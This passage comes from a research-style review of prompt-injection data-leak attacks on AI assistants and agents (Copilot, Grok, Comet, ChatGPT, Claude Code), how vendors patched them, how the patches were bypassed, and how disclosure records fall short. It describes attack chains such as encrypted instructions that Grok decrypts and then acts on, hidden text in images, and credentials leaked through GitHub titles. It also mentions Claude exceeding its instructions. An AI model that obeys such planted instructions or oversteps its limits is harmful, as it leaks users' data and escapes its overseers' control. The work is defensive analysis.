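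The last step of SearchLeak closely resembled EchoLeak. The browser's policy allowed images from Bing, and Bing's image search fetches any picture whose address it receives. Bing carried the stolen text to the attacker's server, as Teams had done in EchoLeak. Although SearchLeak started differently, it is fair to call it a bypass because it violated the same invariant through another relay. The policy has the form of a structural defence, but one approved service that contacts any address is enough to defeat it. Varonis advises organisations to check their approved lists for such services. It reports that Microsoft patched SearchLeak but doesn't say what Microsoft changed, so other relays may remain.

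In the diagram leak, a hostile spreadsheet made Copilot draw a diagram with a fake login button whose link contained the user's recent emails in encoded form. The data leaked when the user clicked the button. According to daily.dev, Microsoft removed the ability to interact with content in these diagrams. TecnetOne dates the change to September 2025. An attacker can't make the button clickable again by rewording the prompt or encoding the data differently.

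In Copilot Personal, a safeguard removed private data from an address before Copilot opened it. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) found that the safeguard covered only the first request. When the researchers told Copilot to perform every action twice, the second request sent the data intact. Varonis suspects that Microsoft had limited the safeguard for speed. Microsoft has patched the flaw.

The attack reported in August 2026 also affected Copilot Personal. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) names the enterprise product as the target, but Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the original report, names the personal one. A link made Copilot run a prompt automatically, search the victim's connected Gmail account and open an address containing what it had found. Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft before publishing Reprompt, so CoSnitch is not clear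 evidence that the Reprompt fix failed. Microsoft took about eight months to patch CoSnitch.

The researchers found the automatic prompt by asking Copilot why a prompt could not run automatically. Its reply described an undocumented setting and the protections that supposedly disabled it, but the setting worked when the researchers tried it. An earlier fix may therefore have been incomplete or have stopped working, though a model's account of its own software is weak evidence.

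### Grok

The Grok leak had no known fix to bypass. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) explains that the user only has to ask xAI's chatbot to summarise a hostile web page. The page contains encrypted instructions and everything needed to decrypt them. A detector that only reads text can't decipher them, but Grok can run code, so it decrypts them and treats the result as the output of its own program. It then puts the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and prompts from the conversation into a web address and opens it without warning the user or asking for approval.

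Adversa AI reported this to xAI on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and it did not answer messages sent on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August, 77 days after the report. Ars Technica found that the leak was still open when it published its article the next day.

If xAI responds by blocking encrypted text, it will remove one attack technique, but Grok will still be able to send data to any address. Adversa AI recommends treating such text as a reason for review, never for blocking. It mainly proposes that the software around the model ask the user to approve outgoing requests to any new destination, showing the full address with the data filled in, and refuse them if nobody is present to approve them.

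Adversa AI used the same encryption trick to make Google's Gemini break its content rules. The attack succeeded much less often by August than it had in June, but Adversa AI couldn't tell whether Google had updated a filter, changed the model or done both.

### Brave's retests of Comet

Comet is a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, with an agent that can act on sites where the user is logged in. Before the launch, Perplexity hired the security company Trail of Bits to test the browser. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports that four prompt injection techniques could extract private data from Gmail.

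Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported a similar flaw in Comet on 25 July 2025. According to Brave's *Agentic Browser Security*, when a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet gave the model part of the page without separating it from the user's request. In Brave's demonstration, hidden text in a Reddit post made the agent find the user's email address, obtain a login code from Gmail and disclose it. This leak differed from those in ChatGPT and Copilot because the agent could use the user's logged-in accounts.

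Swipe Insight reports that Perplexity released a fix on 27 July, that Brave found it incomplete the next day, and that Brave gave notice on 11 August that it would publish. After publication, Brave tested Comet again and updated its post. Willison summarises the update as saying that the fixes had been defeated and the vulnerability remained. Particle.news' *Brave Says Perplexity’s Comet Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch* reports that Perplexity disagreed, saying it had fixed the flaw and knew of no stolen data. Brave competes with Perplexity, but it had published a demonstration that others could check.

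In October 2025, Brave disclosed another vulnerability in Comet, this time in its ability to answer questions about screenshots. According to PPC Land, Brave hid instructions in an image as faint blue text on a yellow background. People could hardly see the text, but Comet's text recognition extracted it and passed it to the model along with the user's question. The flaw had the same cause as the July one, but the instructions arrived through an image, so a fix that only cleaned the text of web pages would have missed it.

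A later flaw in Comet took two patches to fix. Zenity Labs (2026) used a calendar invitation to make the agent read files on the user's computer and send their contents away. Perplexity received the report on 22 October 2025, rated the flaw critical and changed Comet's code to stop the agent from opening addresses that point to local files. VPN Central's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser* (2026) adds that Zenity got past this block on 27 January 2026 by writing the address in another form. Perplexity released a second patch on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed two days later that the attack no longer worked.

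### Routes and techniques

The test for a structural defence also helps to judge these fixes. A fix passes if data could not leave by the route in question even if an attacker wrote all of the model's output.

| Fix | What it removed | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT opens addresses only as supplied | Technique: writing data into an address | Choose among supplied addresses |
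| ChatGPT automatically opens only indexed addresses | Technique: using addresses invented for the attack | Choose among indexed addresses |
| Copilot strips certain links and images from incoming content | Technique: one notation for links, and embedded images | Use other instructions and an approved relay |
| Copilot's diagrams lose interactive content | Route: links in diagrams | Use links outside diagrams |
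| Comet can't open local files | Route: from local files to the agent, after two patches | Steal data from websites |
| ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode | Several routes, for users who turn it on | Mislead the user with a false answer |

The index rule is the hardest to classify. It works outside the model and limits how much each automatic request can reveal, so it is much stronger than a filter that looks for suspicious links. But data can still leak by the same route, though more slowly.

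OpenAI could further reduce how much data can leak by limiting how many addresses the agent opens automatically after it has read private data. Three requests, each to an address from a list of 36, would carry at most about 15.5 bits, too few for a six-digit login code. Such a limit might suit an assistant that answers questions about email, but Deep Research may need to open dozens of pages for one report, and 20 requests would be enough to send a 20-character password made of lower-case letters and digits.

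## Blocking an attack without breaking the feature

Attackers often abuse the same feature that users want, such as Deep Research's ability to open many pages. LlamaIndex's table component answers questions by running code, so its developers could not have removed exec without removing the feature.

*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* requires a patch to deny every request that exploits the reported flaw without denying any legitimate request that the software used to allow. Deleting a feature stops the attack but also blocks legitimate requests, while a narrow filter often allows those requests but misses some exploits. Users tend to notice a broken feature sooner than an attack that still works.

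Blocking an attack without breaking the feature is hardest when users want an agent to act on what it reads. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark by how much the user left to outside content, then ran a standard prompt injection against an undefended agent built on GPT-4o-mini. The attack succeeded in 43.3% of cases where the user had specified everything, and in 63.9% where the agent had to look up a detail, such as the amount of a bill. In other tasks, the user told the agent to carry out whatever it found, for instance on a web page's to-do list, where an attacker's instruction looks like another item. The attack succeeded in 87.5% of those cases, though there were only 24.

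*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 41 defences and finds that 34 of them cannot handle tasks that depend on instructions found in data, because they treat the user's prompt as the only source of authority.

### The LiLCVE repair experiment

Ma and colleagues measured how often AI repair tools could meet both conditions. They tested five repair agents, each with four models, on the 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities in LiLCVE and the 75 other flaws from the same software. Each of the 20 pairings received a description of every flaw it attempted, but no hints about the fix. Two of the agents could work only on Python projects, so they attempted 35 and 50 flaws.

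The researchers prepared the tests in three steps:

1. They turned each proof of concept into a security test and added variants that exploited the same root cause. They kept a variant only if it worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the officially fixed one.
2. They collected tests of ordinary functions that passed on both versions.
3. They counted a patch as successful only if the software still built, every attack failed and every ordinary function worked.

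The security tests replay fixed malicious outputs instead of running a live model, which makes the results repeatable and tests the code at the sink. A patch that only told the model to ignore attackers would not help in these tests, because the code receives the malicious output anyway. But the replayed outputs cannot cover everything a model might write, so a patch could pass every test and still be incomplete.

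On average, the pairings fixed 25.8% of the LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities and 36.6% of the other flaws. All 20 did worse on the LLM-in-the-loop group. The best pairing, the agent OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, fixed 22 of the 41 vulnerabilities in that group. One sentence in the paper swaps the figures for OpenHands with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. According to the results table, that pairing fixed 41% of the LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities and 60% of the others.

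Adding up that table across all 20 pairings shows large differences between categories:

| Category | Successful repairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model output parsing or dispatch | 33 of 60 | 55% |
| Generated code or expression execution | 135 of 400 | 34% |
| Generated query execution | 16 of 132 | 12% |
| Agent or tool action | 12 of 116 | 10% |
| Model output rendering | 5 of 64 | 8% |

Ma and colleagues suggest that code execution is easier to repair because the sink is a visible call to a function such as eval. Repairing a tool that an agent misuses requires deciding which uses are legitimate. The first row is based on only three vulnerabilities and the last on only four.

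The gap between the two groups could partly reflect other differences between them. When the researchers adjusted for one factor at a time, such as severity or programming language, the odds of a successful repair stayed at 0.56 to 0.60 times those for the other flaws. When they adjusted for all the factors together, the ratio rose to 0.78, but they give no margin of error for that figure. The ratio stayed below 1 in each case, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

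Human-written patches also suggest that LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities take more work to fix. Their official fixes changed a median of 43 lines, compared with 14 for the other vulnerabilities, although the median fix in both groups touched a single file.

Of the 571 failed attempts, 219 (38%) kept the feature working but left at least one attack working too. The paper calls this most common kind of failure "security only", a confusing label that means the patch failed only the security tests. Another 120 (21%) blocked the attacks but broke an ordinary function, which the paper calls "functionality only". The paper's summary says that 72.3% of patches passed just one type of test, but these counts come to 59% of the failures.

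### Two failed repairs

The LlamaIndex flaw CVE-2024-12911 let a model's SQL query run directly on SQLite, a database that stores its data in ordinary files. An attacker could create files using SQLite's command for attaching another database file, which creates the file if it does not exist.

One repair agent added a filter that rejected any query containing a dangerous keyword, such as "attach". The filter also blocked harmless queries in which the word was part of a name, such as a column for attachments in a table of emails. LlamaIndex's developers instead used SQLite's authoriser, a permission check built into the database. SQLite works out what a query would do and checks each action against the authoriser, which the developers set to deny attaching a file but still allow ordinary reads. Because SQLite identifies the action itself, the word can appear anywhere in a query, and no rewording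 gets the forbidden action past the check.

The second case is ChuanhuChatGPT's CVE-2024-3402, in which a script in the model's output could run in another user's browser. The component that displays the chat had its built-in sanitisation turned off. The repair agent added escaping to the loop that converts messages for display, which stopped three of the attack variants. But one attack still worked, because the code had an early exit that let messages already wrapped in HTML skip the new escaping.

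The official patch turned sanitisation back on at the point of display, which every message has to pass through. The agent's patch also sanitised text, but it did so on one path to the display and missed a parallel path. PraisonAI's developers had made the same mistake.

### AI-written patches for other software

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tests AI-written patches on six recent flaws. Four were in general software, such as Linux and Chrome, and two were in AI software: Google's Gemini CLI and Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches per flaw. After excluding 400 attempts in which a model seemed to look up the official fix, the researchers classified 6,080:

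- 26.0% fixed the flaw and left the software's behaviour intact.
- 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed something else, for example by rejecting valid input.
- 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both.

Some prompts contained deliberately wrong information about the cause or the remedy. The share of clean fixes fell from 31% when all the information was correct to 15% when it was wrong, so a mistaken vulnerability report can halve the chance of a good patch.

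More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile because they blocked the route to a dangerous operation without removing the operation. In Spring AI, untrusted input could reach a component that evaluates expressions. Both models often escaped certain characters in the input, but replacing the evaluator with a restricted one would have been a sounder fix. Keith Hoodlet, who heads 1Password's research lab, told eSecurityPlanet that excluding the fragile patches left about 17%, which is consistent with a third of the 26% being fragile (*1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*).

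The sample is smaller than the thousands of patches suggest, because they cover only six flaws and results varied widely between flaws. The researchers also chose flaws whose fixes needed changes in several places. 1Password sells security products and has an interest in showing that AI-written patches need expert review, though it has published all the patches for others to check.

The same two models did far better on access-control flaws. In *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 repaired 79.0% of 46 flaws, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 repaired 76.8%. Opus 4.8 repaired only 30.4% when it had to write each patch in one attempt, without exploring the code or running anything. The benchmark had one attack program and one set of functional checks per flaw, so it may have passed some patches that other variants of the attack would defeat.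 The type of flaw, the tools and the strictness of the tests seem to matter at least as much as the model, so no single success rate describes AI-written patches in general.

### Tasks lost to structural defences

Ma, Li and colleagues also measured how defences affect agents' performance when nobody is attacking. They counted how many of 57 AgentDojo tasks in banking, Slack and travel the agents completed. CaMeL tracks where each value came from. Progent and DRIFT restrict the agent to tool calls that fit the user's request, and PIGuard is a detector that screens tool results.

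| Model | No defence | Progent | DRIFT | CaMeL | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 63.2% | 49.1% | 26.3% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 73.7% | 50.9% | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 57.9% | 66.7% | 28.1% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.5% | 78.9% | 59.6% | 38.6% | 45.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 63.2% | 45.6% | 40.4% | 47.4% |

CaMeL reduced completed work by 25 to 51 percentage points, but attacks on it never succeeded more than 1.8% of the time, even when an attacking model adapted them to the defence. With no defence, the standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini 58.6% of the time, so an operator using that model might accept the loss. The case for CaMeL is weaker with Claude Haiku 4.5, where it lowered the adaptive attack's success rate only from 1.8% to 0.5% and reduced completed work by 30 points. An operator whose agent can transfer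 money might still want CaMeL's guarantee, but most others probably would not.

Progent's effect on task completion depended heavily on the work, so it may be a worse compromise than it appears in the table. On 60 more open-ended tasks involving GitHub, shopping and daily life, it cut GPT-4o-mini's completion rate from 46.7% to 6.7%. ROPE, a defence that some of the same researchers designed, checks whether sensitive values trace back to the user. It cut GPT-4o-mini's rate only to 43.3%, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 36.7% to 25.0%. The researchers ran each evaluation once, so differences of a few points mean little, but the fall to 6.7% is too large to be noise.

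Structural defences can also make an agent more expensive to run. When Foerster and colleagues tested CaMeL on computer-use tasks, it increased the models' output from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000, mostly because the planner wrote long, branching plans. Running the models cost $5.40, and adding a check against the page's underlying code raised that to $11.57.

### Harmless text that detectors block

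A detector can block an attack without taking away any tool, but each false alarm may stop the user's task. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured false alarms from fifteen detectors. Liu ran the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks, without a model, and passed the 339 results to each detector. There was no attacker, so every alarm was false.

| Detector | Harmless results flagged | Tasks with at least one false alarm | Attacks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
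|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% |

PIGuard classified a message confirming a password change as an attack with complete confidence. An operator could raise its threshold until it flagged only 1% of harmless results, but it would miss almost every injection in AgentDojo. PIGuard's losses in the previous table are consistent with these false alarms.

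The bottom three rows show that a detector does not have to disrupt ordinary work. Horizon-Labs, trained on text resembling what agents read, also did well on a second benchmark with a different format. But Liu used only fixed attacks, and Nasr and colleagues broke several detectors that had looked just as good on fixed attacks.

Even a low false-alarm rate adds up over a long task. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested leading models as detectors on web pages. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false-alarm rate among the frontier models, at 3.8 to 4.8%. If each harmless page had an independent 4% chance of setting off an alarm, an agent that read 20 of them would have a 56% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.96²⁰).

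### Approval by habit

Asking the user to approve risky actions can provide security without forbidding any action outright, but only if users read the requests. Users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These high rates do not prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless.

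The second article reports a more informative experiment, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the prompt came early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so real users may refuse more often. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these prompts with its own classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

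Users seem to pay more attention when a request is less routine. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A developer might get better decisions by asking fewer, more substantial questions. However, Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Like any other filter, the classifier has to balance false alarms against misses. In its first published tests, a fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones that Claude had attempted in real sessions. A second stage, which reconsidered whatever the first had flagged, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, all of which were cases of Claude exceeding its instructions, not attacks. A false alarm usually does little harm, because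 Claude receives the refusal and looks for another way to do the task. Anthropic says the classifier should not replace careful human review of important systems.

### When a fix removes only an unsafe convenience

Some fixes remove nothing that users need. vLLM's tool-call parser used eval, which can execute code, but the feature only required reading values. PraisonAI no longer loads local tools by default. Automatic loading only saved operators a step, and they can still turn it on. LlamaIndex users can no longer attach database files through a chatbot, but probably few wanted to.

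Many Claude Code users had written broad rules that let the agent run any Python script without asking, mostly for convenience. Auto mode suspends these rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier, but it keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. The agent can still run scripts, but the classifier checks them first.

This reply holds for many ordinary software flaws and some that involve a model. It is less convincing for an agent meant to follow a to-do list or run whatever commands a project needs, because an attack would use the same ability the agent needs to do its job.

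It can also be hard to tell a convenience from a need. The LiLCVE experiment cannot settle this, because Ma and colleagues kept a functionality test only if the official patch passed it, so anything that patch broke did not count as a function worth preserving. A developer can get better evidence before releasing a fix by running recorded, legitimate requests through it and counting how many it blocks, much as Liu did with harmless tool results.

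## What disclosure records contain and leave out

Anyone other than the developer has to rely on published information to judge whether a fix lasted. They need to know what the fix changed, which version first contained it and whether anyone later bypassed it. Public records often omit at least one of these, because people publish them mainly to identify flaws and tell others what to update.

### What each source records

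| Source | What it records about a fix | Link from a bypass to the earlier flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CVE catalogue | Affected product, and preferably the fixed version | Optional, in the description or references |
| National Vulnerability Database (NVD) | The CVE record, plus a list of affected products for some entries | As in the CVE record |
| GitHub advisories | Affected and fixed versions, often with the code change | Sometimes, in the title or text |
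| huntr | The CVE records it publishes for the reports it accepts | As in the CVE record |
| Vendors' bulletins | Whatever the vendor chooses to publish | At the vendor's discretion |
| Researchers' reports | The attack, a timeline and sometimes a retest | Often explicit |
| AI incident databases | A summary of news coverage, sometimes with a patch date | Depends on the coverage |

Version 4.0 of the CVE Program's rules, from 2024, requires each record to name an affected product and the type of vulnerability. It only recommends naming the fixed version, so a compliant record can omit it.

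When a fix is incomplete, the rules also let the organisation that assigns CVE identifiers choose whether to give the remaining weakness a new identifier or reuse the old one. The organisation should explain how the flaws and fixes are related when this is useful, but it can do so in ordinary prose, so nobody can find all the bypasses by searching a single field. PraisonAI's missed recipe path is easy to find because the advisory's title includes the earlier CVE identifier. If the organisation had reused that identifier, a count of CVEs would have shown one flaw and no bypass.

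Failures of attack detectors are even less likely to appear in the catalogue, which is therefore a better guide to failed code patches. Under the same rules, getting past a detector should not count as a vulnerability, with exceptions such as when the product explicitly claims to detect the pattern it missed. If a developer trains a detector on a reported prompt injection and a reworded version gets through, the new wording may not qualify for a CVE unless it also exposes a flaw in the application, such as a data leak.

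Assigners also have to decide whether a risky setting is a vulnerability. The rules advise against a CVE when an authorised user makes a well-documented change to the default configuration. Langroid's full_eval setting was off by default and carried a warning, yet the flaw in it received a CVE in July 2026. Another assigner could have decided differently, leaving one fewer flaw in the project's record.

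The NVD republishes every CVE record. Until April 2026, NIST, the US standards agency that runs the NVD, aimed to add a severity score and a list of affected products to each one. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and although NIST added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, it could not clear its backlog. It now adds details only to records that meet its priority criteria, and re-examines a changed record only if it knows the change materially affects those details (NIST, 2026). If a developer corrects the record months later to show which version contains the fix, the NVD's product list may stay wrong until someone asks NIST to check it.

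GitHub's advisories usually link to the code change, which makes them the most useful of these records for studying open-source fixes. But 18 of the 50 advisories that Gomez-Rangel and colleagues studied had no usable weakness category. The researchers also searched the NVD with the same keywords, but most of the relevant entries duplicated advisories they already had.

### Fixes that leave no public record

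A hosted assistant can change overnight without a version number that users can check. OpenAI (2025) says in its CVE policy that it will generally assign identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, but generally not to flaws on its own servers. The policy excludes jailbreaks, other unsafe model behaviour and "defense-in-depth fixes", which add a further layer of protection. It covers only flaws found outside OpenAI's usual internal security work.

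Under this policy, the successive fixes to ChatGPT's handling of links would generally not receive CVEs. Their history comes mostly from Tenable, Radware and Rehberger, who published because they had found flaws. If OpenAI quietly fixed another leak that no outsider had noticed, the public could not count that fix, whether it succeeded or failed.

The case for OpenAI's policy is that a CVE mainly helps people find and update vulnerable software, and ChatGPT's users have nothing to update. But a company whose employees connected their email accounts to ChatGPT may want to check whether data leaked before the fix. The CVE rules recommend an identifier for any flaw that could cause significant harm, even if users do not have to act, and they forbid assigners to base the decision solely on the type of technology, such as cloud or AI.

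The record format can cover hosted services. It has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services, and assigners can identify an affected product by date instead of version. Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to EchoLeak even though it fixed the flaw on its own servers.

Vendors sometimes publish nothing even about software that customers have to update. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes prompt injection attacks by the researcher Aonan Guan on three agents that work inside GitHub projects. In one, Guan put instructions in the title of a proposed code change, and Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review followed them and posted credentials in a public comment. The attacks on Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent also started from text that an outsider could submit.

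Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025, rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100 in November. It also expanded the security advice in its documentation. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, at first called its flaw a known issue that it could not reproduce, but paid $500 the following March. Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of the three published an advisory or assigned a CVE.

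This lack of an advisory is harder to defend than OpenAI's policy on hosted services, because a project can keep using an old version of such a tool indefinitely. Security scanners look for known CVEs, so they would not warn the project's owners. Without an advisory, there is also no date from which to measure how long a fix lasted, and no record of the earlier flaw for a later report to cite.

Vendors sometimes disclose such attacks. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) covers later research showing that a single malicious GitHub issue could make Claude Code run an attacker's commands and expose credentials. Anthropic released several patches and assigned CVE-2026-54316. A study that relied on CVEs would include this flaw but miss Guan's, although both involved prompt injection through GitHub and stolen credentials.

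### Wrong versions and false entries

Even when a flaw has a CVE, the version data can be wrong. The CVE record for CrewAI's file-writing flaw, CVE-2026-37007, links to the code change that fixed it but gives no fixed version. Other databases listed an inferred range of affected versions that ended at 1.10.2rc1, a pre-release, implying that later versions were safe. But version 1.11.0 was still vulnerable in Garware's tests, so a scanner that relied on the inferred range would have wrongly reported 1.11.0 as safe.

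The PraisonAI advisory mistakenly listed version 4.5.139 as containing the fix, which first appeared in 4.5.140. Garware confirmed this by searching the published packages for the name of the new opt-in setting.

Mistakes like these can distort a measure of durability. A researcher who successfully attacked PraisonAI 4.5.139 might record a bypass on the day of the fix, when the package did not yet contain the fix. The remedy would also differ, since developers who leave a patch out of a release need to correct their release process, not the patch.

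Sometimes the published code does not show whether a flaw was fixed. An advisory for LlamaIndex lists version 0.12.41 of its core package as the fix for a file-path flaw. Garware found that the function named in the advisory was identical in that version and the one before. The developers may have put the fix in another function, so Garware left the case out of the study instead of calling the patch ineffective. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues also excluded a flaw in the application Onyx, because its recorded dates put the fix 107 days before the vulnerable version.

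Some CVE entries describe flaws that do not exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository and found that 54 were AI fabrications. The fabricated entries had still reached the NVD. Nobody can bypass the fix for a flaw that does not exist, so a study that counted such entries as fixed would overstate how durable fixes are.

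Incident databases have a different weakness. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI and uses AI to summarise and classify it. Its entry *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* reports that "incidents of data theft had already occurred" before OpenAI's patch. The monitor classifies the case as an incident, meaning actual harm, rather than a hazard.

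The ZombieAgent entry names no victim and gives no date for any theft. Radware built the attack itself and reported it privately, so the summary may describe a successful demonstration as a real theft. The entry also does not mention ShadowLeak, the attack whose fix ZombieAgent bypassed. Readers should check the researchers' original report before using such an entry as evidence of harm or of a failed fix.

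### Where researchers look

The projects with the most advisories are not necessarily the least secure. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues selected 89 applications with more than 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. All 21 application advisories in the study came from ten of these. Many of the other 79 probably had serious flaws that nobody had reported, or that their developers had fixed without an advisory.

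One framework, vLLM, accounted for 18 of the study's 50 advisories. Its developers may be more willing than others to publish advisories. Treating every project without advisories as secure would reward developers for not keeping records.

Datasets built from these records have the same gaps. LiLCVE, for example, covers only components listed on huntr, so it excludes hosted assistants such as ChatGPT. It is a good source for studying how open-source developers repair code, but it cannot show whether OpenAI's or Microsoft's fixes last longer.

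Advisories also come in bursts. The 470 that Suwansathit and colleagues classified for OpenClaw appeared over 75 days, about six a day. Many of the flaws had probably existed for some time before researchers began examining the project.

A wave of testing can make old fixes look more durable than new ones. Suppose developers release one weak fix in January 2024 and another in January 2026, and nobody tests either until March 2026, when someone uses a new AI tool to bypass both. The first appears to have lasted 26 months and the second only two, although both could be bypassed from the start. A study can partly correct for this by comparing fixes over the same calendar period, if researchers tested them about equally hard.

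The volume of testing is changing. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that assigners had published more than 67,000 CVEs by mid-September 2026, and that AI-assisted research was adding to the number.

New discoveries take time to become public records. At a forum in July 2026, Ben Edwards of Empirical Security pointed out that people still have to review and coordinate each finding before it becomes a CVE (CVE Program, 2026). Other speakers described maintainers struggling with duplicate reports and AI-generated reports of flaws that did not exist. A bypass may therefore wait longer for a public record when maintainers are busiest, and some may never get one.

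### What a useful record would contain

Measuring durability would take only a few additional facts about each fix. Here is what a record for PraisonAI's opt-in setting could look like, compared with version 4.0 of the CVE rules:

| Information | Example | CVE rules |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | tools.py must not run unless the operator has opted in | Not required |
| Type of fix | A check before loading, added to two source files | Not required |
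| Fixed version, confirmed in the published package | 4.5.140 | Version recommended, confirmation not required |
| Related flaws | CVE-2026-44334 and CVE-2026-47398, both missed paths | Explanation recommended when useful |
| Retests, with dates | In 4.6.31, original trigger blocked but recipe path open | Not required |

If a record stated the invariant a fix is meant to enforce, others could decide whether a later flaw is a bypass or something new. If it also gave the type of fix, they could compare filters with structural defences without having to read each patch, as they must now. For a hosted assistant, the vendor could give the date of the change instead of a version.

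Retests would be the most useful addition to disclosure records, especially retests in which the fix held, because researchers rarely publish failed attempts to break a patch. Researchers who plot survival curves for fixes now have to assume that a fix with no reported bypass still works. A dated retest would give them an observation to use instead.

Vendors would have some reason to state the invariant narrowly, so that fewer later flaws counted against the fix. Publishing it could also help attackers by telling them what to try to violate. That risk is small for open-source software, because attackers can already read the patch, but greater for a hosted service. A vendor could reduce the risk by checking for sibling paths before publishing the invariant. The extra work may be a more serious obstacle, because many maintainers already have more reports than they can handle.

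### Current proposals and duties

Several reforms would improve parts of these records. In September 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a framework for making CVE records more accurate. O'Flaherty says the framework covers governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of the records. In August, NIST asked the public how to modernise the NVD for AI-assisted vulnerability research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

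The CVE Program is also trying to stop assigners from combining several flaws in one record. Its latest rules, version 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. At a meeting eight days later, its board planned a further change to make the relevant recommendations mandatory, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026). It also planned a review of known combined records and penalties for assigners who repeatedly break the rules.

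The way identifiers are assigned could change how many bypasses the catalogue appears to contain. RyotaK's eight ways around Claude Code's command check share one identifier, CVE-2025-66032. The rules call for separate identifiers when developers can fix flaws independently. That favours eight records here, since Anthropic could have blocked each dangerous option separately, although its decision to replace the whole denylist at once favours one. A durability study would do better to count fixes and list the known ways around each, since splitting a record does not make the original fix any weaker.

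For AI products, the main question has been which flaws should receive a CVE. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) describe a draft playbook covering prompt injection and malicious model files. The working group that drafted it found that most problems arise in applications rather than in models. NVIDIA similarly argues that CVEs should generally cover applications and frameworks, because tendencies such as memorising training data are statistical properties of a model that developers have to manage in the application.

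That approach suits a flaw such as LlamaIndex's use of exec, which has a definite location and a patched version. It works less well when a vendor responds to an attack by retraining the model. Even without a CVE, users would benefit from a public note of which attack the vendor trained against and how often it succeeded before and after retraining.

At the July forum, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys called for CVE information to show relationships between vulnerabilities more clearly. He was concerned about attackers who combine several flaws, but a standard field for these relationships could also link a bypass to the fix it defeated. The forum reached no clear consensus on how far to change the CVE Program.

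The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. From 11 September 2026, it requires manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available, they must also send a final report describing the flaw and the corrective measure.

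These reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Act does not require anyone to release them to the general public. The duty to report does not apply to a bypass that only researchers have demonstrated, such as ZombieAgent. The Act covers remote processing that a product needs in order to work, but it may not cover an assistant offered only as a website.

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will also have to publish information about the vulnerabilities they have fixed, including the affected product, the severity and what users should do. This should make silent fixes, such as those for Guan's attacks, harder to justify in products the Act covers. The Act does not require manufacturers to state the invariant or publish the results of later tests.

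## How often fixes are bypassed

Wang and colleagues judged 24 of the 300 fixes in their survey (8%) ineffective and connected them to 34 later vulnerabilities. That 8% is the most direct figure for software built around language models, but most of the 24 fixes were for ordinary bugs, so it is not the bypass rate for prompt-injection fixes.

### Where the 8% comes from

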